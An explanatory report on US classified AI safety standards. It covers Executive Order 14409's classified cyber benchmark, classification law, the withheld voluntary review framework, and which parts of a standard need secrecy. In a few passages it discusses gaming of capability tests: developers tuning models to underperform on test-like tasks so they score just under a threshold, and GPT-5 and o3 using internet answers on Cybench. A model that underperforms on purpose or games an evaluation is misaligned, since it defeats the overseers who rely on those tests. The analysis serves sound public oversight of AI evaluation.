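# Classified AI safety standards and public accountability for how they are set and applied

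## Safety standards and the rules of classification

An AI safety standard is a rule for judging artificial intelligence models. A government classifies all or part of one when it believes that publishing it would damage national security. The United States began to build a classified standard in June 2026, when President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which directs agencies to develop a classified way of measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. A classified standard creates an accountability problem. The public relies on it for protection, and an AI company may hold back a product because of it, but neither can read it to check whether it measures the right thing or whether officials apply it evenly. How serious this problem is depends on which parts officials keep secret and on the law that lets them do so.

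### The seven parts of a safety standard

Suppose a government fears that criminals with little training could use an AI model to break into the control systems of water utilities. A standard for preventing this has seven parts. The numbers in the example are invented.

| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| The risk | Unskilled criminals use a model to break into water utilities |
| The test tasks | Fifty simulated utility networks, each with flaws that an intruder could exploit |
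| The method of drawing out the model's best performance | Testers give the model hacking software, switch off its refusals and allow ten attempts at each network |
| The threshold | 30 networks breached |
| The model's result | 34 networks breached |
| The decision, and who makes it | The head of a security agency finds that the model has crossed the threshold |
| The consequence | The developer lets the utilities' defenders use the model for a month before its general release |

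A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with scoring rules, and elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance. Elicitation alone can determine whether a model passes. With one attempt per network and no hacking software, the same model might breach only 12 networks and pass, so readers learn little from a published threshold of 30 unless the testers also describe their elicitation effort. The decision is also separate from the threshold, because if the agency head may weigh factors other than the score, a model that breaches 29 networks could still face the consequence.

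A government can publish some of these parts and keep others secret, and American secrecy law allows this. For example, the government could name the risk and the deciding official but withhold the fifty networks.

### How the United States classifies information

Presidential orders set most American classification rules, with information about nuclear weapons as the main exception. The order in force is the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). In August 2026, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives office that supervises the system, still described the order as the source of the rules in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

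An official may classify information under the order only if four conditions hold. The official must have what the order calls original classification authority. The information must belong to the government, be under its control, or have been produced by or for it. It must also fall into one of eight subject categories. The official must determine that unauthorized disclosure "reasonably could be expected to result in damage to the national security" and be able to identify or describe that damage.

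The expected damage determines the classification level. Confidential requires damage, Secret requires serious damage, and Top Secret requires exceptionally grave damage. An official with significant doubt about the level must choose the lower one, and an official with significant doubt about the need to classify at all must leave the information unclassified. The order creates no right to judicial review of that last rule, so nobody can enforce it in court.

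Original classification authority belongs to the President, the Vice President, and the agency heads and other officials whom the President designates. They may delegate it in writing to subordinates with a continuing need for it, who must take yearly training that covers how to avoid overclassification. Other staff classify "derivatively." When they quote or summarize classified material, they copy its markings onto the new document, often with the help of a written classification guide. One original decision about a benchmark could therefore determine how every later memo that mentions a score is classified.

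The eight categories are broad:

- military plans, weapons and operations
- information from foreign governments
- intelligence activities, sources and methods, and cryptology
- foreign relations
- scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security
- programs for safeguarding nuclear materials
- vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure
- weapons of mass destruction

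The list does not mention AI, but its categories can cover AI safety work. A test of whether a model can break into water utilities fits under infrastructure vulnerabilities, and probably under scientific matters too. Officials may also classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a further connection that meets the standard. A benchmark assembled from public hacking exercises could qualify if the selection showed which weaknesses worried the government.

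Officials may not classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of material that needs no protection. These bans matter for AI testing, where a scoring mistake is an administrative error and a finding against one company's model helps its rivals. But the bans depend on an official's purpose, which an outsider who cannot read the material will rarely be able to prove. Officials who break the rules knowingly, willfully or negligently face sanctions ranging from a reprimand to removal.

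The order also requires classifiers to mark which parts of a document are classified and which are not. Where the classified part is small, they must move it to a classified addendum whenever practicable. An agency writing down the water-utility standard could not stamp the whole text Secret merely because the part about the fifty networks qualified.

To read classified material, a person needs a favorable finding of eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need-to-know", meaning that the person requires access to perform or assist in a governmental function. An AI company's engineer who has a security clearance and wants to learn why a model crossed the threshold may therefore still have to persuade the agency that the answer serves the government's work.

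An official who classifies a record must set a date or event for its declassification. If no earlier one is possible, the default is ten years, which the official can extend to 25. A benchmark classified in 2026 on the default term would be declassified in 2036. Agency heads can keep some older records classified for longer, including records whose release would impair American code-making and code-breaking systems or reveal current weaknesses in infrastructure. Those exemptions could well cover parts of a cyber test.

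Two procedures can force an earlier review. The order encourages people with authorized access to challenge classifications, and their agency must offer an impartial reviewer and protect them from retribution. People without access can request a "mandatory declassification review" if they describe the document well enough for the agency to find it. That is difficult when the document's existence is itself classified, because the agency may refuse to confirm or deny that it exists. Requests to an intelligence agency must also come from an individual, so an AI company could not file one with the National Security Agency (NSA) in its own name.

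Appeals from both procedures go to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose members are senior officials of the executive branch. Its rulings bind every agency unless the President overturns them. ISOO counted more than 1,200 appeals in the panel's queue in August 2026, over half of them there because an agency had missed a deadline. The panel decides only whether information still needs protection, so it cannot rule that the threshold of 30 was poorly chosen or that the testers miscounted.

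### A developer's own test results

Under Executive Order 13526, an agency can classify an AI test result only if the government owns, produced or controls it. If a company writes its own fifty networks, pays for its own test and records 34 breaches, the result is private and no agency can classify it. If government testers run their own tasks on the same model and also count 34 breaches, the government may classify the result because it produced it. The same applies when a company runs the test under a government contract, because it produces the result for the government. A company that receives classified tasks and writes a report on them must protect whatever the report reveals about those tasks.

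The rules are less clear when a company voluntarily shares its private results with an agency. The agency controls its own copy and any analysis that its staff write from it, but it is doubtful that this gives it any control over the company's original, and the order does not define "control". President Carter's 1978 order was clearer. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), by the House Committee on Government Operations, quotes a passage from that order that barred officials from classifying the product of private research unless the government acquired a proprietary interest in it or the researcher had drawn on classified information. The present order has no such provision and relies on the ownership condition alone.

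Private work can also become secret through the patent system, because the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 requires the Patent Office to impose a secrecy order on a private application when a defense agency asks for one. Orders on private work appear to be a minority. The committee counted about 3,500 secrecy orders of all kinds in force in 1980. Of the 1,117 renewals that the Department of Energy had sponsored in a year, 924 covered inventions by the department or its predecessors and only 76 covered privately owned applications.

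### Restricted Data and the *Progressive* case

A much stricter rule applies to nuclear weapons information. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and on the use of that material to produce energy, except for data the government has declassified or removed from the category. The definition applies regardless of who owns the data. A physicist who works out a bomb design at home from library books may therefore have produced a government secret, which is why lawyers describe Restricted Data as "born secret" or "classified at birth".

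The government applied the idea to a magazine in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works. The editors sent a copy to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical accuracy. The department answered that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those portions. The magazine refused, and the government sued to stop publication. In a brief quoted by the New York Law Journal, the government argued that the article would still be Restricted Data even if parts of it were Morland's original work.

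Morland and the editors replied that everything in the article was already public. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Judge Robert Warren (1979) disagreed, relying partly on an affidavit from the physicist Hans Bethe, who stated that the public literature did not contain the design concepts. Warren thought the article could help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster, though he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, since building one takes a large industrial base. His main argument was that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe press freedom but could be reversed, while wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war and could not be reversed. He also saw "no plausible reason why the public needs to know the technical details" to debate nuclear policy. He proposed mediation by a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives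 and a lawyer or retired judge, all with clearances. The two sides did not agree to it, and he issued the injunction on March 26, 1979.

The injunction failed to keep the information secret. Other publications printed it, the government dropped the case, and the article appeared in the November 1979 issue, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. No higher court ever reviewed Warren's decision, and the House Committee on Government Operations called its value as a precedent unclear. The committee also asked why the government had authenticated the article by suing over it. The Secretary of Defense had sworn in a public affidavit that Morland described the basic principles correctly. Energy Department officials conceded at the committee's hearings that no statute forbids a private citizen merely to possess Restricted Data. The case is some evidence that a court will enforce secrecy over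 private work when the feared harm is extreme enough, but it is stronger evidence that such secrecy fails once several people can work out the same thing independently.

Current regulations soften the born-secret rule. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), officials presume that new information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is classified as such until the Department of Energy's Director of Classification decides. But only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can make that determination for privately generated information. They must do so in writing, and the department must then announce in the Federal Register that a determination was made. The director must also weigh how much publication would contribute to public discussion. Officials may not use the category to withhold information that bears solely on public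 health and safety or the environment. Executive Order 13526 has no equivalent ban, even though nuclear secrecy is in most respects the harsher system.

Under the Federal Register text of Executive Order 14409, AI capabilities are not automatically classified from the moment they exist. The results of a developer's private cyber tests stay outside the classification system. Results from private tests on nuclear weapons questions may fall within it, because a model's answers could contain weapon design data, which the Atomic Energy Act covers no matter who produced it.

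### Classified and unpublished material

Much secret material about AI models is not classified. Agencies hold controlled unclassified information, which law or government policy requires them to protect even though it does not meet the test for classification. In nuclear security, for example, the Department of Energy's *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* sets its own access limits and penalties for unclassified information about atomic energy defense programs. A company may keep its test methods confidential as a trade secret because they are worth money as long as competitors lack them. Two parties may also bind themselves to secrecy by contract, through a nondisclosure agreement.

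"Unpublished" is a better word than "classified" for all such material, because the rules depend on who withholds it. When an agency classifies a test result, Executive Order 13526 forbids doing so to hide error, limits how long the result can stay classified, and provides an appeals panel. None of these rules apply when a company withholds the same result as a trade secret, so the company can keep it secret for as long as it wishes. Declassified material can also remain unpublished. An agency that declassifies a document after a review request must release it unless another law justifies withholding it, so a declassified benchmark could be withheld because it contains a developer's commercial information.

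### The governance wrapper

A governance wrapper is the set of publishable documents and institutions around a secret standard that lets outsiders hold the deciding agency to account without reading the standard. The classification system has its own wrapper. Under the Obama administration's order, the criteria for secrecy are public, agencies must publish an unclassified version of their periodic reviews of classification guidance, and the appeals panel must publish its bylaws and inform the public of its final decisions. The 1,200 waiting appeals show that a wrapper can be formally in place and still work slowly.

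For an AI safety standard, the wrapper can contain these elements:

- A process description tells the public who tests a model, who decides and in what order, while the tasks and the threshold stay secret.
- An unclassified summary is a version of a secret document or decision that officials write for publication or for the affected developer.
- A cleared oversight body is an institution outside the deciding agency whose members may read the classified material and report on it.
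- Public reports give regular figures, such as the number of models that the agency tested and the number that crossed the threshold.
- In an outside audit, independent examiners compare the agency's conduct with its own procedures.
- Rights of notice, reasons and appeal let a developer learn of a decision, understand its grounds and contest it.
- Technical verification uses cryptography or similar methods to prove facts about a test, for instance that every model faced the same tasks, without disclosing the tasks.

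## The classified benchmark for frontier AI models in the United States

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 requires agencies to build a classified test of how well an AI model can carry out cyber operations, and to design a voluntary framework for developers to submit models to that test. In the order, President Trump called only the test classified, but his administration has also kept the framework from the public. Since October 2026, it has argued in a lawsuit that national security requires this secrecy.

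### Who builds the test and who applies it

The order, as published in the Federal Register, required the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), and the Department of Homeland Security to develop a "classified benchmarking process" within 60 days, by August 1, 2026. The Department of War was to act through the Director of the NSA, and Homeland Security through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks. The three departments had to consult the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy at the White House; the President's science adviser; and the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

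NIST houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main AI testing unit, which was already evaluating leading developers' models before their release. The order does not mention CAISI. Some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources.

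The benchmark covers only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that could help a novice grow a dangerous virus would not qualify if its cyber capabilities were weak. The order contains no further definition of a covered frontier model. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), pointed out this gap to Congress in July and expected agencies to fill it by August 1. It also said it was unclear which organizations should do the technical benchmarking work and with what resources, since the order relies on existing budgets.

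The Director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and, as appropriate, other officials of the Department of War, but does not need their agreement. The Treasury and NIST help build the test but are not guaranteed a role in the determination.

The order does not make entirely clear what he determines. The sentence that gives him the power begins with "Such a determination" and follows a clause about setting the threshold, so on a strict reading he sets the threshold. But the order names nobody else to decide whether a particular model has reached it. Mingyan Liu, writing in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), reads the order as giving him both jobs. She objects that one official sets the standard and rules on results under it, with no outside expert to catch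 errors. In the water-utility example, the same person would choose the threshold of 30 networks and decide whether a model that breached 34 had really crossed it.

The NSA also has a stake in the models it judges. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on the use of AI for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. It also directs the NSA Director and three other officials to help industry secure its data centers and AI technology, which could include joint testing. The NSA will therefore decide which models developers should open to the government early, while being one of the agencies expected to use the most advanced models. There is no public evidence that this has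 influenced a determination, but the order does not require the NSA to publish its determinations.

Agencies are to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not specify who judges what is appropriate. A general clause at the end rules out any right that a company could enforce against the government, so a developer is not entitled to see its own model's result.

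### How a developer takes part

The framework begins with a developer asking the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model. The order leaves it to the developer to ask and sets no deadline for the answer.

If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". The order links these partners to the security of critical infrastructure, and an earlier section mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organizations that might use covered models for defense. The framework is supposed to specify the requirements for the government's access, which cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure.

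The order's 30-day period comes before a developer gives a covered model to its partners, though news reports often describe it as a period before public release. Examples are Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, in Fortune, and *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, from CBS News. A developer that planned to give a model to its partners on March 31 would open it to the government on March 1 at the earliest, and the public release could follow in April, in June or never. The order sets no length for the partner stage, so a covered model could reach the public much more than 30 days after the government first receives it.

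The order also gives the government no new power to act on what it finds during those 30 days. Even if officials discover that a model can break into a power grid, Section 3 does not let them demand a fix or delay the release. The Congressional Research Service says participants may face more probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It also warns that federal systems holding these details would become a target for attackers, which is a reasonable argument for keeping some of the material secret.

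Developers and the government then "collaborate" to select the trusted partners. The order sets no eligibility criteria and no rule for settling disagreements. Early access to a powerful model is valuable, so this gives officials some influence over which companies benefit. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that it could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

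The final clause of Section 3 says that the section does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only Section 3, so agencies keep the powers they hold under other laws. In June, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, from sharing its two strongest models with foreign nationals, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting*. Developers will probably consider this when deciding whether to volunteer.

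How voluntary the arrangement is in practice is disputed. Writing for Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing to obtain the framework, Allen (2026) claims in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products. The order's text does not support this, because it lets a developer ignore the framework and release its model. Allen could still be right about how officials behave, but the government is withholding the records that would settle the question. The Congressional Research Service has the opposite concern, that the framework will miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to identify the risks.

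### From Mythos Preview to the signed order

The order grew out of events in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model was unusually good at finding security flaws. Tom's Hardware reported that the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave it to a limited group of organizations so that they could look for weaknesses in their software first. The trusted-partner stage in Trump's order is similar, except that the government gets access before the partners and helps choose them.

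Officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a possible order that spring. An early draft would have made the reviews mandatory. A draft that Trump declined to sign in May gave the government 90 days instead of the final order's 30. According to CBS News, he called off the first signing because he did not want the federal government to slow innovation, which probably explains the shorter period. He signed the final version on June 2.

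### The halt to CAISI's public reports

One week later, on June 9, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented the order. Gizmodo's account of the story named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. Gizmodo expected CAISI to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies, in which case testing would continue but the public would no longer see the results.

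The White House has not explained the halt. Anonymous officials told the Journal that it came amid growing concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, told the newspaper only that implementing the President's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort" involving many agencies.

The order does not require the halt. It creates a new classified benchmark and contains nothing about CAISI's existing tests or publications. Unless an official has separately classified those reports, they are unpublished but not classified. CAISI's earlier openness was also more a practice than an obligation. NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government access to new models but, as the Congressional Research Service notes, did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

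Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. Budd (2026) argued that open findings help outside researchers and the companies that build models and benchmarks. His main example was CAISI's research on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. He credited that research with exposing security weaknesses that American businesses could then avoid. CAISI had published evaluations of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026.

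Budd supported the NSA's involvement and asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". The title of his office's announcement, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, omits that qualification (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). The qualification would let officials withhold anything sensitive. But the DeepSeek example is a strong case for publication, because a report on a Chinese company's downloadable model exposes no American developer's trade secrets. The remaining argument for withholding it would be that it might show attackers how CAISI tests models.

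The letter appears to have had no effect. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. In November, CAISI was still not publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. By then the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and had no permanent leader. The White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about the center.

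### The framework's completion in August

On August 3 a White House official announced that the framework was "complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would begin using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor reported the next day that AI companies, including those three, had not yet seen the details. Both accounts could be true if the companies had read the draft but not the finished text.

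According to The Straits Times, Anthropic and OpenAI had complained of inconsistent government reviews and hoped that the new rules would make reviews more predictable. On August 4 officials briefed a group that included both companies, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller firms. Forlini described the document under discussion as a draft and could not establish whether it was final. Companies that officials had not briefed would have to decide whether to join the process without being able to read its terms.

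The public learned of one important rule through the press. *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, an Agence France-Presse story in The Standard, cited an Axios report that the framework would apply only to closed models, which their developers keep under tight control. Open models, which users can download and modify, would be exempt. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the same exemption.

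Trump's order does not distinguish between open and closed models. It defines covered models by their cyber capabilities, and an open model can be as capable as a closed one. If the reports are correct, the administration decided to leave open models out of the review without publishing the decision or its reasons. Agence France-Presse suggested that the aim was to help American companies compete with China, whose developers release many open models. That may be a good reason, but it has little to do with a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

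Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called the decision not to publish "baffling" and argued that the most important technology in the world should not have "secret, voluntary rules". As of September 10, the administration had still published nothing. CBS News reported that day that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review or even disclose that one had taken place. The public knew that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model only because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had chosen to mention it. He called the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organization, wrote to the White House that month asking it to release the framework.

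### Whether the framework is classified

The word "classified" appears once in the order, in front of "benchmarking process". Axios treats the threshold as classified too, which is the natural reading because the process is partly meant to set the threshold. The paragraph on the voluntary framework does not describe anything as classified. It mentions confidentiality and nondisclosure as conditions on the government's access to a developer's model, and these conditions are not a reason to withhold the program's rules.

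In August the White House appeared to accept this reading. Asked about the framework, the official told Axios that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The Next Web reported that the framework was not classified. On that evidence, officials could have released the unpublished document whenever they wished.

On August 7, Protect Democracy asked the Commerce Department for the complete text in its *Combined FOIA Requests* (Protect Democracy, 2026). The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. On September 1, Protect Democracy sued the department, the Treasury and two White House offices. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, the group asked the court to order disclosure of the unclassified framework by the end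 of the month.

The science adviser's office first released 132 pages, almost all of them blacked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found little in them beyond the fact that Kratsios and the government's chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four matters: the framework's text, the identities of the trusted partners, the legal authority for the program, and the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for information about software vulnerabilities.

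The government refused this narrower request on October 30. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal. The details come from Bot Mutiny, a little-known news site. Its article *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) covers the government's letter and its Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and gives the legal ground for withholding it. The government found 30 records totaling 60 pages and released none, even in part.

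One of the records is a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". It is dated July 31, which supports the White House's claim that it met its deadline. The government withheld the document under three exemptions. The most important is Exemption 1, which applies only to records properly classified under an executive order, so the government is claiming that at least part of the framework is classified.

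This is difficult to reconcile with the August statement. The official may have been speaking loosely, or an agency may have classified the text afterwards. Perhaps only some passages are classified, in which case the rules in Executive Order 13526 on marking classified passages and moving them to an addendum should have made a partial release easier. But the government says it cannot separate out any releasable information. That is hard to believe of the whole document, because Trump's order already publicly lists the subjects the framework must address.

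The other two exemptions do not depend on classification. Exemption 3 covers records that another statute protects, and the government cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 5 covers presidential communications, legal advice and internal deliberations. If the government means deliberations, the claim is weak, because that privilege protects discussion before a decision and the White House had announced that the framework was complete. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds. The White House treated the framework as unclassified in August, but the government now claims in court that it is classified.

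The index also gives some idea of how officials choose trusted partners. It lists 28 messages to AI companies, sent between June 25 and September 17, that identify partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The government says it is withholding the messages because the partners' names come from confidential customer lists that the National Cyber Director's office (ONCD) had received. This suggests that developers propose their own customers and the office approves them. The dates also show that officials were clearing partners five weeks before they finished the framework that was supposed to govern the process.

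The index's only item on legal authority is a draft executive order of May 24, with a discussion between Cairncross's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. The government withheld this item too. The published order cites "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" but no particular statute, so outsiders still do not know which laws the administration believes it is using.

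The framework remains undisclosed. On December 3, officials met companies that had signed the White House Accord, a separate voluntary agreement from September. The milestones in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) concern company boards, auditors and internal controls.

### The status of each part of the standard

The order and the later disclosures show the following about each of the seven parts of a safety standard. "Known to participants" means a developer in the program may have the information, although the order does not guarantee it.

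| Part of the standard | Status | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| The risk | Public in outline | The order names advanced cyber capabilities but no specific kinds of attack |
| The test tasks | Classified | They belong to the classified benchmarking process |
| The method of drawing out the model's best performance | Classified | It belongs to the same process |
| The threshold | Classified | Axios reports that agencies will share it with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
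| The model's result | Known to participants; formal classification unknown | Agencies may share assessments, and neither they nor the developer must publish them |
| The decision, and who makes it | Decision-maker public; individual decisions known to participants | The NSA Director decides, and a developer need not reveal that it asked |
| The consequence | Public in outline; full terms known to participants | The government gets up to 30 days of access before trusted partners do, on terms in a framework that it now claims is classified |

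## Which parts of a safety standard need to be secret

Of the seven parts of a safety standard, the test tasks have the strongest case for secrecy, because they can contain working attack methods and lose much of their value once developers have seen them. The case for hiding an exact threshold is weaker and depends largely on whether the tasks are secret. Officials can publish the risk, the decision-maker and most of the consequence with little harm to security, and can publish the elicitation method and the results in less detail. British and American government testers have already published a good deal of this material about some of the most capable models.

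### The arguments for secrecy

A realistic hacking test can teach people how to hack. In the water-utility example, the fifty simulated networks must contain flaws that an intruder could really exploit. If testers copied a flaw from a real utility's control software and the maker has not fixed it, anyone who reads the task learns how to attack that utility. Even if every flaw is already public, the selection shows which ones government experts consider most dangerous, and the answer key shows how to combine them.

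The records of a test can be as sensitive as its tasks. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which introduces an open set of simulated networks for testing AI models, reports that models found vulnerabilities outside the benchmark. Testing a capable model may therefore reveal attacks that the test's designers did not know about.

If a foreign intelligence service learns that the threshold is 30 networks out of 50, it also learns that American officials tolerate a model that breaches 29. If it obtains the tasks as well, it can see which attacks the testers simulate and which they overlook, and could look for a model that is good at the overlooked ones. This is a strong argument for keeping the tasks secret, but the threshold alone reveals much less.

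Published tasks can also end up in a model's training data, so that the model recalls an answer it could not work out. A model with internet access can look up answers during the test. When CAISI searched its test logs in 2025, it found three instances in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had used answers from the internet to solve challenges from Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking puzzles, and one in which OpenAI's o3 had done so. In a test for dangerous capabilities, this kind of error makes a model look more dangerous than it is. It wastes officials' time and may delay a harmless product, but it does not let a dangerous model through.

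Deliberate tuning is more dangerous because it pushes the score down. A developer that wants to avoid the consequences of a high score could train its model to fail at tasks like those in the test while leaving most of its hacking skill intact. The British government body that tests frontier models, now called the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), kept the details of its methods confidential for a similar reason: "to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed" (AI Safety Institute, 2024).

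However, a developer needs the tasks or close copies of them to tune its model precisely. A developer that knows only that the threshold is 30 out of 50 unseen networks cannot tell whether its model would breach 25 or 35. Repeated testing weakens this protection if officials report the score after every submission, because the developer can adjust the model and resubmit it until it scores 29. Developers also have limited incentive to do this under Executive Order 14409, since they can stay out of the process. The incentive would be much stronger under a mandatory rule, or if customers came to treat a finding of "not covered" as a sign of safety.

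Officials, companies and researchers have all defended some secrecy, though often for something other than the standard itself. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pushed for security considerations to play a bigger role in model evaluation. In May, NIST (2026) announced agreements that allow CAISI to test models in classified environments, and explained that developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that all three companies signed. A model that no longer refuses dangerous requests needs to be tested in a secure building, but this does not explain why the public should not know what the testers are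 looking for.

*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) proposes a new classification system that would treat the highest-risk models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets. Jason Ross Arnold is a political scientist who has written extensively on the harms of excessive government secrecy, but he thinks transparency cannot protect AI companies from Chinese espionage. Classification would stop a thief from copying a model, but that is not a reason for the government to also hide how it decides which models are high-risk. Arnold himself suggests some factors for the thresholds, such as autonomous decision-making.

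In *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino want intelligence officials to develop indicators of when AI capabilities are approaching thresholds of national security concern, and to tie those indicators to defined responses such as stronger export controls. They would share threat information at "appropriate classification levels", which implies different versions for different readers. They also call for accredited outside evaluators, who would need to know at least part of any standard they applied.

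### The risk

An adversary gains little from reading that officials fear attacks on water utilities, but if officials hide the risk, the public loses an important chance to ask whether they have left out a more serious one.

UK AISI has published more detail about the risks it tests for than Executive Order 14409 gives. Its 2024 description of its work named chemical and biological misuse, offensive cyber operations, societal effects, autonomous systems and the strength of developers' safeguards. It also said that other risks fell outside this first agenda. When officials learn of a risk from a secret source, such as an intercepted message about a plan to attack a particular city, they could make an exception and name the sector but not the city.

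### The test tasks

A government can describe a hacking test in detail without releasing the test itself, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has done. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that runs from initial reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that the steps form nine milestones and that the goal is to steal data from a protected internal database. To do this, a model has to steal passwords or other credentials, move from machine to machine and analyze unfamiliar software.

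The institute's post does not include the network's files, its particular flaws or the commands that worked. Readers can therefore judge whether the test resembles a real attack but cannot use the post to carry one out. The institute also acknowledges that the test is limited because the network has no active defenders and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. The American government could publish a similar description of its own benchmark. But the British test represents a generic, weakly defended company, and a test modeled on a real utility would need a vaguer description.

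Officials were able to share some test material with a company even for nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the nuclear arsenal, spent a year testing Anthropic's models in a secure environment. It then gave the company a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic, the agency prepared the list at a classification level that allowed the agency to share it with the company.

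Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into concerning and benign. The company had to protect its users' data and the NNSA had to protect its secrets, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were correct.

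These figures are less impressive than they look. The classifier's only errors were failures to flag concerning prompts, so the percentages imply that about 73% of the prompts were concerning and only about 80 were benign. With no false alarms in 80 prompts, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 3 or 4%. Few ordinary users ask how to build a nuclear weapon, so even a 1% rate could produce more false alarms than real detections. In use, the classifier wrongly flagged conversations about news from the Middle East. Another tool, which reviews related conversations together, recognized them as harmless.

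The comparison with a cyber benchmark is imperfect. The classifier monitors conversations rather than measuring what a model can do, and no government decision about a release depends on it. Nuclear weapons design also changes slowly, while independent researchers find new software flaws all the time. And the NNSA gave its list to a company, which does not help the public judge it.

Testers outside government often keep their tasks private but publish the scoring rules. The ARC Prize Foundation does this with part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles. In *Introducing SOLVE+*, the AI security company Irregular sets out a public scoring system for long attack scenarios, which it developed alongside its own test suite. NIST is taking a similar approach with a platform that will grade models on exclusive data, according to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026).

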